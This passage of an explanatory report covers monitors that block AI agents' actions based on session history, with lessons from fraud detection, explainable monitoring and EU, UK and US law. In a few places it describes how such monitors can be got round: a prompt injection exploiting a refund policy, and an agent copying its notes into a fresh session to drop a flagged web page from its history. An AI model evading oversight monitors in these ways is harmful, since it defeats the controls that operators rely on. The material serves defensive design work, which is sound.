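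A refused payment gets no such label, because a customer can't dispute a charge that never went through. Fraud the system missed often shows up in later disputes, but a wrongful refusal may leave no trace unless the customer complains. Tan and colleagues estimated their false alarms from similar payments the system had allowed. Han and colleagues ran their models on small-business payments for eight weeks without letting the models intervene, much like AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode. They could then see what happened to payments the models would have stopped, but the fraud also went through.

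### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a system flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 payments:

| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 100 | 90 |
| Genuine | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are fraud. The general formula for this share is

fd ÷ (fd + (1 − f)a)

where *f* is the fraud rate, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate.

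Catching every fraud would raise the share of alerts that are real fraud to only about 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 15%. When fraud is this rare, extra history makes alerts more trustworthy mainly if it clears genuine payments, for example by showing that the customer buys from the same shop every week.

Companies often limit the number of alerts directly. Ant intervenes in only 0.5% of payments, because each intervention inconveniences genuine customers. If 1 in 1,000 payments were fraudulent, 100,000 payments would include 100 frauds and lead to 500 interventions. Even if the system ranked every fraud above every genuine payment, at least 400 of those interventions, or 80%, would affect genuine payments.

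The number of false alarms also depends on what the company counts as a cost. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues count a fixed handling cost for every alert and the full amount of every missed fraud. One of their methods flags a payment if the expected loss is at least the handling cost. If an alert costs €5 to handle, this method flags a €500 payment once the chance of fraud reaches 1%. Of every 100 payments at that threshold, 99 are genuine.

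If the company also counts €50 for the trouble that a false alarm causes a customer, the threshold rises to 10%. At that point the expected fraud loss is €50, and so is the expected cost of an alert (€5 plus 90% of €50). Correa Bahnsen and colleagues say their method could include a cost for irritated customers, but their experiment didn't. Their savings figures therefore leave out most of the harm from wrongful refusals.

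That harm is hard to estimate from the other studies as well, because none of them reports how many genuine customers a live system turned away. Han and colleagues say that Ant monitors false declines in its online experiments but give no figures. Tan and colleagues report accuracy only as a difference from another model, because company policy prevents them from publishing more.

### A published threshold

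Bolton and Hand argued in a 2002 review that publishing fraud detection methods in detail gives criminals the information they need to evade detection. US law takes a more open approach to large cash transactions. A bank must file a report if a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. It must add up separate transactions if it knows they are by or for the same person.

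Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in cash on Monday morning and $5,000 that afternoon. The total is $11,000, so the bank files a report. If the customer makes the second deposit on Tuesday instead, neither day's total reaches the reporting threshold. The bank needs only one running total for deposits and another for withdrawals, and both reset each business day. Anyone who knows the rule and their own transactions can predict the result. A report doesn't stop the transaction, so an honest customer loses little.

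But a criminal can make the same calculation and deposit $9,000 a day. Congress responded in 1986 by making it a crime to split up transactions to avoid the report. This offence, known as structuring, applies even if the money is legal.

The daily total is a simple, predictable rule, but it ended up needing a vaguer one to back it up, the ban on structuring. That ban is much harder to apply because it depends on the customer's purpose. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 in cash every day may deposit exactly what a money launderer would. To tell them apart, the bank has to look at a longer history and learn something about the business. It may then file a separate suspicious activity report, which it generally must keep secret from the customer.

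Publishing a limit doesn't always weaken it. The $5,000 transfer cap limits the loss even if an attacker knows the number. But a $10,000 deposit is only a sign of possible crime, so that threshold becomes less useful once criminals know to stay below it. A rule that flags the sixth payment in an hour has the same weakness.

Secrecy doesn't stop attackers from adapting either. In one case that Han and colleagues describe, someone whose payment failed tried again with a new card, then with another card and a new device. The third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. More patient attackers build up a routine-looking history before they misuse an account. A longer window helps against rapid attempts that fall just outside a short one, but it can also give a patient attacker more credit for months of good behaviour.

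### What applies to AI agents

As in fraud detection, if harmful actions are rare, most refusals will be wrong unless the false-alarm rate is very low. Some labels will also be missing, because an operator who blocks an action may never learn whether it was safe. Counts and sums are also easy to keep for an agent, and they should catch bursts such as repeated transfers or mass deletion.

An operator could adopt Worldline's division of work by refusing obvious violations at once and having a slower monitor review the full session afterwards. This works if someone can reverse the action, as a bank often can with a card payment. The operator would have to hold an irreversible action, such as sending an email, until the slower review is finished.

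Few operators have as much data as a card company. Worldline had tens of millions of payments to study, while Anthropic's test of real overreach by its coding agent used 52 actions. Han and colleagues' results suggest a partial remedy. After training on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories, their model needed only 76 labelled risky payments to outperform the same kind of model trained from scratch on all 732. An operator with plenty of ordinary session logs might be able to do the same with few known incidents, though no one has shown that the method works for agents.

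The greatest difference between cardholders and agents is that most cardholders have fairly stable habits. An agent may edit code in the morning and book flights in the afternoon because its user asked it to, and its behaviour can change suddenly when the operator installs a new model. A tool call that is unusual for the agent may be what the current task requires. The user's request and the task's permissions are therefore likely to be a better guide than a long record of the agent's past behaviour.

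## What can a blocked user or agent be told?

When a monitor blocks an action because of earlier events in the session, a useful explanation identifies those events and what the user can still do about the refusal. An ordinary error message such as "You don't have permission to send this email" does neither, and it is misleading if the agent sent a similar email an hour earlier. With a full session log, the user has to work out which entries mattered. Operators sometimes have good reason to withhold a useful explanation, because it may help an attacker or expose someone else's secret.

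### Two reasons for one refusal

Suppose a monitor blocks an agent from emailing outsiders once the agent has read both confidential data and untrusted text, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A user asks the agent to email a supplier.

| Step | Proposed action | What the monitor notes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the public price list | nothing | allow |
| 2 | open the customer list | confidential data | allow |
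| 3 | check the calendar | nothing | allow |
| 4 | open a web page | untrusted text | allow |
| 5 | open the salary file | confidential data | allow |
| 6 | email the supplier | | refuse |

A set of past events is sufficient for the refusal if the monitor would still refuse step 6 with only those events in its history. The set is minimal if removing any event from it would change the verdict. Here {2, 4} and {4, 5} are both minimal, because each contains one confidential file and the web page. Asking for the smallest set doesn't decide between them, since both have two events.

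A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the history that would have reversed the verdict. Without the web page read at step 4, for example, the monitor would have allowed this email. Removing only the customer list would not have reversed the verdict, because the salary file would still have been enough to block the email, but removing both files would have. Under a rule like this one, where extra events can only take rights away, a set of removals reverses the verdict exactly when it includes at least one event from every minimal sufficient set. Step 4 belongs to both sets here, and steps 2 and 5 together include one event from each.

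Some refusals occur because a required event is missing from the history. If AWS's share-sale rule blocks a sale because nobody approved it, the useful counterfactual adds the missing approval: "With a matching approval in the past hour, the engine would have allowed this sale."

Lists of events also explain spending caps badly. Suppose an agent has made ten payments of $500 under a $5,000 cap and now asks to send $2,000. Any seven of the earlier payments are enough to justify a refusal, so the monitor could give 120 different minimal lists. Telling the agent that it has $0 left to spend explains the refusal much better.

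A counterfactual describes the rule's verdict on an edited log, not what the agent would have done. If the web page told the agent to open the salary file, the agent might not have taken step 5 without step 4.

It can also be bad advice, because an agent that learns step 4 was the problem could copy its notes into a new session whose history doesn't include the web page. The monitor would then allow the email, even though the notes might contain the attacker's instructions. Reading the page in one of Kravchenko and colleagues' temporary branches would be safer, because the branch can return only a few fixed fields.

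A monitor may need more memory to explain a refusal than to make it. To reach its verdict on step 6, it needs only one bit for confidential data and one for untrusted text. If it also stores the step that first set each bit, it can report {2, 4}. But it would have no record of step 5, so it couldn't report to the user that avoiding the customer list would not have helped.

### Reasons that a program can check

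*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues) presents EXPLANATOR2, a monitor that outputs a proof with every verdict. Its rules use time-limited operators such as SINCE.

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* in one of the paper's examples could stand for the conditions on publishing a contract. The agent may publish if a manager's and a lawyer's approvals were both in force at some event one to two hours earlier, and nobody has edited the contract since.

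| Event | Hour | Free of edits | Manager's approval | Lawyer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 3 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 6 (request to publish) | 4 | yes | no | no |

Event 1 is too old, so only events 2 to 5 can satisfy the rule, and none does. Lima and colleagues give three valid proofs, which in this version would read:

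- Someone edited the contract at event 4, and the manager's approval was missing at events 4 and 5.
- Someone edited the contract at event 4, and the lawyer's approval was missing at events 4 and 5.
- The lawyer's approval was missing at events 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The proofs that mention the edit have six parts each, and the other has nine. EXPLANATOR2 returns a proof of the smallest possible size, because small proofs tend to be easier to understand. In this case it returns the one about the manager. That proof correctly explains the refusal, but it doesn't list everything that has to change. A user who relied on it might get the manager's approval, wait an hour, and then find that the monitor still refuses because the lawyer's approval is missing.

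Proofs suit temporal rules because such rules can fail in several ways. The required event may not have happened within the time limit, something may have cancelled it afterwards, or the session may not have run long enough for the rule to be satisfied. A proof shows which of these applied, and at which events. It can also show that something, such as an approval, did not happen, which a list of log entries can't do. The steps of the proof mirror the definitions of the operators, so anyone who understands the rule should be able to follow it. EXPLANATOR2 also has a web page where a user can click a verdict to see the events behind it.

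An auditor can check a proof without trusting the monitor that produced it. Lima and colleagues built a separate checker that tests whether a proof follows from the rule and the log, and they used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the checker correct. The checker can't detect that an approval is missing from the log, or that the operator wrote a rule backwards, as in AWS's example rule on trading without an adviser. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* acknowledges the same limit in its own monitor, whose verdicts are "relative to the captured trace".

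In tests on a log of 100,000 events, with rules that refer only to past events, EXPLANATOR2 was about as fast as most of the other monitors. It used more memory than any of the others, because a proof it produces can contain the entire log.

The rules in those tests can't compare values, such as the recipient of a refund with the sender of an earlier payment. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, extends the method to events that carry data. Their tool, *WhyMon*, adds a graphical display and a verified checker for these richer rules.

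### Reasons that a language model writes

A monitor built on a language model can give fluent explanations for its refusals, but these are more model output and don't record how it reached the verdict. The model might write that the web page at step 4 could contain hidden instructions when the word "salary" in a file name had triggered the refusal. The rule it cites may not be the cause either, since DynaGuard usually kept its verdict when Li and colleagues deleted the rule that an example had broken.

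An operator can test a written reason by deleting the event it cites and rerunning the monitor, several times if the verdicts vary. But an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the reason was false. In the six-step session, the customer list is part of a genuine reason for the refusal, yet deleting it doesn't change the verdict even under a fixed rule, because the salary file can take its place. A fairer test would delete both.

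Language models may be more useful for wording reasons than for finding them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates models' explanations of denied requests. One of its set-ups gives the model every minimal set of facts sufficient for the denial and asks it to explain them all. One set, from rules for US food aid, is that the applicant is enrolled at least half-time in higher education and meets no student exemption. An operator with coded rules could likewise use the code to find every set, have a model explain them, and then check that the model's text mentions each one. For the contract, the user would learn about both missing approvals.

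### When the reason should stay secret

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) covers systems in which permission might depend on the time of day or the temperature of a room. Users may not know why such a system refused them, but a full explanation could reveal a confidential policy. The paper's system, Know, stores the policy as a decision diagram, a graph that tests one condition at a time until it reaches "allow" or "refuse". Know uses cost functions to choose which way of getting access to suggest, and a second policy, the meta-policy, limits what the suggestion may reveal. According to *Models for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Kapadia, 2005), administrators can also adjust the feedback for each user, depending on how much that user seems to threaten the policy's secrecy.

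A more recent system uses the same two ideas, and its authors work through an example. The policy in Chowdary and Sural (2026), in *EXTree*, allows access to three groups:

- administrators
- interns with medium clearance
- managers in human resources with low clearance

The system refuses a human resources manager with medium clearance. Changing someone's role carries a penalty of 80 and changing their clearance a penalty of 70, so the lowest-penalty remedy is to lower the manager's clearance. This is an odd suggestion, and an administrator who saw it might suspect a mistake in the policy.

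EXTree also lets the operator hide a condition from particular people, and the search then skips that condition. If the operator hid clearance from this manager, the easiest remaining suggestion would be to become an administrator. Hiding a minor condition could therefore encourage people to ask for far more power than they need.

When a refusal is based on history, the blocked user or agent cannot change the past events behind it. Suggestions have to concern what they can do next, such as getting an approval or waiting for an event to fall outside the rule's window.

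The law sometimes requires secrecy, as with US banks' suspicious activity reports. British law has a similar offence called tipping off. A suspect who knew about a report could move the money or destroy evidence. But the US rule covers only the report and anything that would reveal it, not the underlying transactions. An operator could similarly show users their own recorded events without disclosing that one of those events had prompted an investigation.

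An explanation can also reveal what someone else did. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an information barrier between a bank's advisory and trading teams. If a monitor enforcing that barrier blocked a trade because the advisory team had opened a certain client's file, giving the trading team that reason would itself breach the barrier.

### When the refusal is the leak

Withholding the reason doesn't help if people can work out the secret from the refusal. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives Kobbi Nissim's example of a database that answers questions about groups but must not reveal any individual's number. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the database refuses.

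If the largest number were above 5, the answer wouldn't let the user identify any individual's number. The answer would reveal too much only if it were 5, because three numbers that add up to 15, with none above 5, must all be 5. A user whose query is refused can therefore work out all three numbers.

Later answers can make an earlier refusal more revealing. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and no user may learn any of them to within 1. The database refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so the user can tell that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The database then gives the sum of the second and third as 50, which rules out the high values. The user now knows that the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. A system that ignored its own refusals when judging the next question would fail to detect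 this disclosure.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to stop such leaks. The system decides whether to refuse using only the questions and its past answers, never the hidden numbers. Once it has given the sum as 15, it always refuses to name the largest number, because for some numbers with that sum the answer would reveal too much. The user could have predicted this refusal, so they learn nothing new from it. The system therefore refuses some questions it could safely answer, such as this one if the numbers were 3, 5 and 7.

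An agent monitor could use the same method for the contractor who might infer a merger from a refused email. It would have to judge the email using only events the contractor already knew about, so its verdict couldn't depend on whether the assistant had opened the merger file. The operator would then have to choose between blocking routine emails when there is no merger and allowing risky ones when there is. In return, the contractor could foresee every verdict. Secrecy requires that predictability here, although operators often treat the two as opposites.

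### What vague refusals cost

Unexplained refusals can make a system less secure. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied what administrators did when a system blocked a legitimate request. They found that administrators often granted too much access, in many cases because they changed settings by trial and error. Xu and colleagues argue that a fundamental cause is poor feedback, which leaves administrators without a precise understanding of the problem.

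Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Multiview* that 38.1% of the cases in their study introduced a security mistake. They describe an online question about a web server that was blocking access, to which the most popular answer was to turn off the server's access control completely. Such mistakes can last a long time because users report refusals but seldom complain about having too much access.

Shen and colleagues built a tool that tries changes to the settings and reports which ones would let the request through and what else each would allow. They tested it with 11 professionals and 9 graduate students on five real problems. The share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, and diagnosis took 62.0% less time. Because the tool reports much more than the reason for a refusal, the study is stronger evidence for giving detailed help to people who can change the rules than for giving everyone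 longer error messages.

In the six-step session, too, an administrator who sees only "email refused" may exempt the agent from the rule. An administrator who can also see that a confidential file and a web page led to the refusal could read the draft and approve only that message.

Agents also do better when a refusal gives a specific reason. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested a monitor on 70 cases in which an attack led to a refusal. When the monitor explained which condition had failed, the agent finished the user's task after 50.0% of refusals, compared with 32.5% when the message was only "Tool call denied". No attack succeeded with either message. Across all 70 cases, the explanation raised the number of completed tasks from 37 to 42. The benefit is promising, but the sample is small.

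Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien's refusals to be more detailed still, naming the argument that failed and including the source code of the check. That was usually enough on Toolathlon, but on AgentDojo the agent followed only 17 of 54 refused calls with a call that the monitor allowed. With no other way to do the task, it usually repeated the call or gave up. An explanation can help an agent correct its own mistake, but if the policy is wrong, the agent needs someone who can change it.

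Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien against a model that had a copy of the policy when it searched for attacks, so an operator can explain these rules without losing any of the protection they measured.

Disclosure can still make a loophole easier to find. In the refund example, the policy checks the recipient and the amount separately. An attacker who knew this could send the user $1 to become an eligible recipient, then use a prompt injection to request a "refund" of the $800 that someone else had paid. Secrecy might delay that attack, but the proper fix is for the policy to check the recipient and amount together.

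### Warnings before a refusal

People can often avoid a refusal if they know the limit beforehand. In Sapien's tests, agents could read their policy before they started. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the allowlist blocked only one call across all four models, because the agents otherwise kept to the listed tools. On Toolathlon's 108 longer tasks, it blocked 81 calls, so advance notice doesn't prevent every refusal, especially when an agent believes it needs a forbidden tool.

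When rules depend on session history, the best time to warn an agent is before an event that removes a permission. In the six-step session, the monitor could warn the agent before step 4 that opening the web page will block email to outsiders for the rest of the session. The agent could then send the email first, or read the page in a branch. After step 4, it would need an approval or a fresh start to send it. Kravchenko and colleagues' monitor already gives such warnings.

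An early warning is also safer than a later explanation. Before step 4, the agent hasn't read the web page, so instructions on the page can't affect how it uses the warning. By step 6, an attacker may control the agent and could use any information from the monitor to plan the next attempt.

The simplest advance notice is a running total, such as the visible balance under a transfer cap. An attacker who sees the balance still can't transfer more than what is left. A visible risk score offers less protection, because an attacker can stop just short of the threshold.

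Even a running total can leak information if several people share it. Suppose two teams have a joint budget, and the balance falls from $3,000 to $1,000 while one team has spent nothing. That team now knows that the other has spent $2,000. Separate budgets prevent this, but then one team may run out of money while the other has plenty left.

Operators should therefore explain fixed limits and users' own events by default. They have a stronger case for withholding the details of suspicion scores, ongoing investigations and other people's actions. They also don't need to give everyone the same explanation. For the refused email at step 6, the messages might be:

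| Who receives it | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| Agent | it can't email outsiders for the rest of this session without the user's approval |
| User | the web page and either of the two confidential files were enough for the refusal |
| Administrator | the same events, the rule, and what each possible exception would allow |
| Supplier | the message is delayed, and whom to contact about it |

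The message to the supplier doesn't mention the salary file or the customer list. If the supplier disputes the delay, whoever handles the complaint needs the full explanation, even if the supplier never receives it. The law may also entitle the user or the supplier to more detail than the operator would choose to give.

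## Who can appeal a verdict built on history, and what does the law require?

A user who knows why a monitor refused an action can start to dispute the refusal. The type of error determines what they must prove and who can correct it. The law helps mainly when someone has lost credit, a payment account or access to an online platform. It rarely covers a monitor that blocks an agent's tool call.

### Three disputes and a cascade

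Take the $5,000 transfer cap again. The monitor has refused the supplier's third $2,000 instalment because the session total stands at $4,000. The user could object in three ways:

| Objection | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The event didn't happen, or the monitor misread it | the second payment bounced, so the total should be $2,000 | anyone who can check the bank's records |
| The event happened but shouldn't count | a malicious email triggered the earlier transfers | someone who may make exceptions |
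| The rule is wrong | the company has a contract to pay $6,000, so the cap is too low | whoever sets the cap |

A reviewer who can only compare the log with the rule will reject the second and third objections, because the log is accurate and the monitor applied the rule correctly. The third is also poorly suited to individual appeals, because whoever reviews one instalment usually can't change the cap, and other people blocked by it may never have complained.

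If a monitor uses session history, an event whose verdict is overturned may have influenced many later verdicts, and the operator has to recompute all of them. Under a stateless rule, the operator only has to correct the verdict on that action.

Suppose an operator gives users a strike whenever their agent breaks a rule on sending email. The first strike brings a warning, the second a ban on bulk email, and the third closes the account. Each strike expires after 90 days.

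| Day | What the agent did | Strikes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | emailed 500 people who, according to the monitor, had not agreed to it | 1 | warning |
| 30 | sent a forbidden type of attachment | 2 | ban on bulk email |
| 60 | sent a newsletter despite the ban | 3 | account closed |

On day 75, the user proves that all 500 people had agreed, and the operator reverses the first strike. If the operator corrects only that entry, the account stays closed. If it subtracts one from the total, the account reopens with two strikes. If it replays the rule from day 1, the attachment becomes the first strike and brings only a warning. The newsletter then breaks no ban, so the user should have one strike.

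The operator could object that the ban was in force on day 60 and the user ignored it. Courts often expect people to obey an order until a higher court lifts it. On that view, the newsletter still counts as a strike, and the account reopens with the ban in place. Either policy is defensible, but the operator should choose one in advance, or reviewers will decide the same case differently.

The operator replaces the overturned event, recomputes the monitor state *m* after each later event, and runs *F* again on each later action. It can stop once the recomputed state matches the original one, because the verdicts will be the same from then on. Suppose an agent opened confidential files at steps 2 and 5, and the operator decides that the first file was never confidential. If the monitor stores one bit for "confidential file read", the operator only has to recheck the verdicts at steps 3, 4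 and 5. If the monitor reads the full transcript, its state never matches the original again, so the operator would have to rerun every later check, and a language model's verdicts might change for reasons unrelated to the correction.

A replay can't show what the agent would have done if the monitor had allowed an action. If the agent responded to a refusal by ordering from another supplier, reversing the refusal doesn't cancel that order.

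Strict replay can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose the monitor wrongly refuses a $2,000 payment and then allows two more $2,000 payments. If the operator now makes the first payment, the total rises to $6,000, which is over the limit, and a replay would refuse the last one. Taking that money back from a supplier who relied on it would be unfair. The operator should use the replay only to lift refusals, and accept the overspend because the mistake was its own. If the overturned event was a forged approval, though, the operator also needs to review the actions that the approval allowed.

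### Strikes that expire

Online platforms have used expiring strikes for years. YouTube removes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days, and each strike lasts 90 days. Strikes on Facebook last a year.

Expiry limits the damage from mistakes that nobody appeals. A user with one wrongful strike gets a clean record after 90 days without doing anything. But expiry doesn't undo what the strike has already caused. If the operator in the email example takes until day 100 to decide the appeal, the first strike will have expired, and a reviewer might dismiss the case as pointless even though the account is still closed because of that strike.

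Appeal deadlines cause a related problem, because many people ignore a first warning. EU law requires most platforms to accept complaints for at least six months. If strikes last a year, a January strike can count toward closing an account in October, after the deadline to dispute it has passed. The user can complain about the closure, but the law doesn't specify whether that complaint can reopen the January strike. An operator can avoid this by letting people dispute an old event whenever it contributes to a new penalty.

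### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the broadest rules on automated decisions. Article 22 applies when a system makes a decision about a person without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

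In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided who owes these duties when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, explains that the court relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also worried about a gap in protection if Article 22 didn't apply to the agency. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

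The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores for agents' actions. If a bank turned away customers almost automatically because of such a score, the seller might legally be making the decision. The bank wouldn't necessarily be the only decision-maker just because it set the threshold.

A second ruling deals with what the person must be able to learn. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, the customer's credit score was good. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, and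 it may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

This suggests that a verdict based on history should name the earlier events that counted. The sum at stake was also small, so a refusal can matter even when it involves much less than a mortgage.

A company can't refuse outright by citing trade secrets or other people's data. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure would suit a verdict that depended on a colleague's actions, since a neutral reviewer could check those events without revealing them to the person who complained.

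These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the package, warned that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft from the member states appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February. Until a new law takes effect, the current Articles 15 and 22 apply.

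### Refused credit, refused payments and closed accounts

US law entitles people to reasons when a lender refuses them credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant they may ask for them. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but sets no fixed number.

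America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the limits of this duty. A lender can't just cite its "internal standards" or a failing score. But it may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. An applicant might therefore learn that their payment history counted against them but not which payment, and so have trouble spotting an error in the record.

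US credit law usually doesn't require a bank to give reasons when it declines a card purchase at the till, which is one of the most common kinds of history-dependent refusal. Regulation B excludes these refusals from "adverse action" unless they amount to closing the account, worsening its terms or denying a request for more credit. The official interpretation gives the example of a card used so heavily in a short time that fraud seems likely, the pattern a velocity rule detects. If an action falls under both the definition and an exclusion, the exclusion applies, according to the text in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*.

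The CFPB has also withdrawn its guidance on algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using a complex algorithm still had to give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned them against picking the nearest item from a sample form if it wasn't the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give the principal reasons, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. But lenders can no longer cite the circulars for what the duty requires when a model made the decision.

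Payment law in the EU and UK comes closer to what a blocked agent needs. If a bank refuses a payment order, it must tell the customer, give the reason if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal, unless another law forbids disclosure. These duties help with a bounced payment or a wrong total, but they give the customer no right to challenge the bank's rule itself.

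The UK has added protection for customers whose whole account is closed. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account, with an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand. They must also explain how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Exceptions apply, such as when the provider suspects serious crime. A single blocked payment doesn't trigger these rules.

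### Platforms and high-risk systems

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out a fuller appeals process. It applies when a hosting service restricts someone's content or account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Article 17 requires the service to give a specific statement of reasons, including the facts behind the decision and whether it used automated means. Article 20 lets users of online platforms complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Small companies are mostly exempt from Article 20. Under Article 21, users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees.

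Article 23 requires a platform to consider a person's history before suspending them for frequently posting clearly illegal content. The platform must first warn them, and it must consider how many violations there were, what share of the person's posts they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. A simple three-strikes rule would not meet that standard, because it would treat ten illegal posts among twenty thousand the same as ten among twelve.

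Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to an explanation. The text reproduced in *EU AI Act* covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out that this right, unlike GDPR Article 22, also covers decisions in which a human takes part. But Article 86 doesn't give the affected person a right to have the decision reconsidered.

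Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. But the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then.

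*New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the leasing industry body Leaseurope, confirms that credit scoring is one of the listed uses. However, the Act's list excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The AI Act and Regulation B thus both leave out fraud checks, the area where companies have the longest experience of judging people by their recent history.

### Where a refused tool call fits

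Most refusals of an agent's tool call fall outside all of these rules. A refusal usually delays a task without changing anyone's legal position or seriously affecting their life. The agent has no legal rights, and its user is often a company, which the GDPR doesn't protect as a data subject.

| What happens | Rules that may apply |
|---|---|
| A company's monitor blocks an email to a supplier | none of these |
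| A monitor stops a transfer before it reaches the bank | none of these |
| The bank refuses the transfer | EU or UK payment law |
| A US lender rejects a loan application that the agent filed for its user | Regulation B |
| A platform suspends the account through which the agent sells goods | DSA Articles 17, 20 and 21 |
| A monitor locks a customer out of their savings, with no human involved | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 |
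| An employer dismisses someone because of an AI assessment of their work | AI Act Article 86 |

The user can end up with an unpaid instalment in both the second and third rows, but there is a duty to explain only in the third. An operator could contractually promise its customers the same reasons and corrections that a bank would owe them.

Whether a refusal is serious enough to count can depend on context. Blocking an agent from submitting a form is trivial if the user can submit it tomorrow, but if the form is a claim for housing support due tonight, the user could lose their home. A monitor that sees only tool calls may be unable to distinguish these cases, so operators whose agents handle benefits, housing, health or jobs should assume that some refusals will be serious enough to count.

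### What reversal rates show

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years of the DSA, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

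These figures show that review corrects many decisions, but 30% isn't the platforms' error rate. People are more likely to appeal if they think they'll win, and many who could win don't appeal. The 52% comes from an even more select group, mostly people who persisted after losing or skipping their first appeal. Some outside bodies also decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send them the disputed content, so a reversal may only mean that the platform didn't take part.

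An operator can't tell from appeal statistics alone what share of a monitor's wrong refusals get corrected. Suppose a monitor refuses a million actions, and users appeal 10,000 of the refusals and win 3,000. The reversal rate is 30%, but the successful appeals account for just 0.3% of all refusals. The operator checks a random sample of 1,000 refusals and finds that 20 were wrong. That suggests about 20,000 errors in total, of which appeals corrected about 15%.

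A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, since the monitor could be accurate or reviewers could be approving whatever it did. Reversals of refusals also don't measure how many harmful actions the monitor allowed. History-dependent rules make reversals harder to count. If correcting one mislabelled file lifts twelve later refusals, the operator could report one reversal or thirteen. It should publish both numbers, because the larger one shows how far the mistake spread.

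### The case for a right to contest

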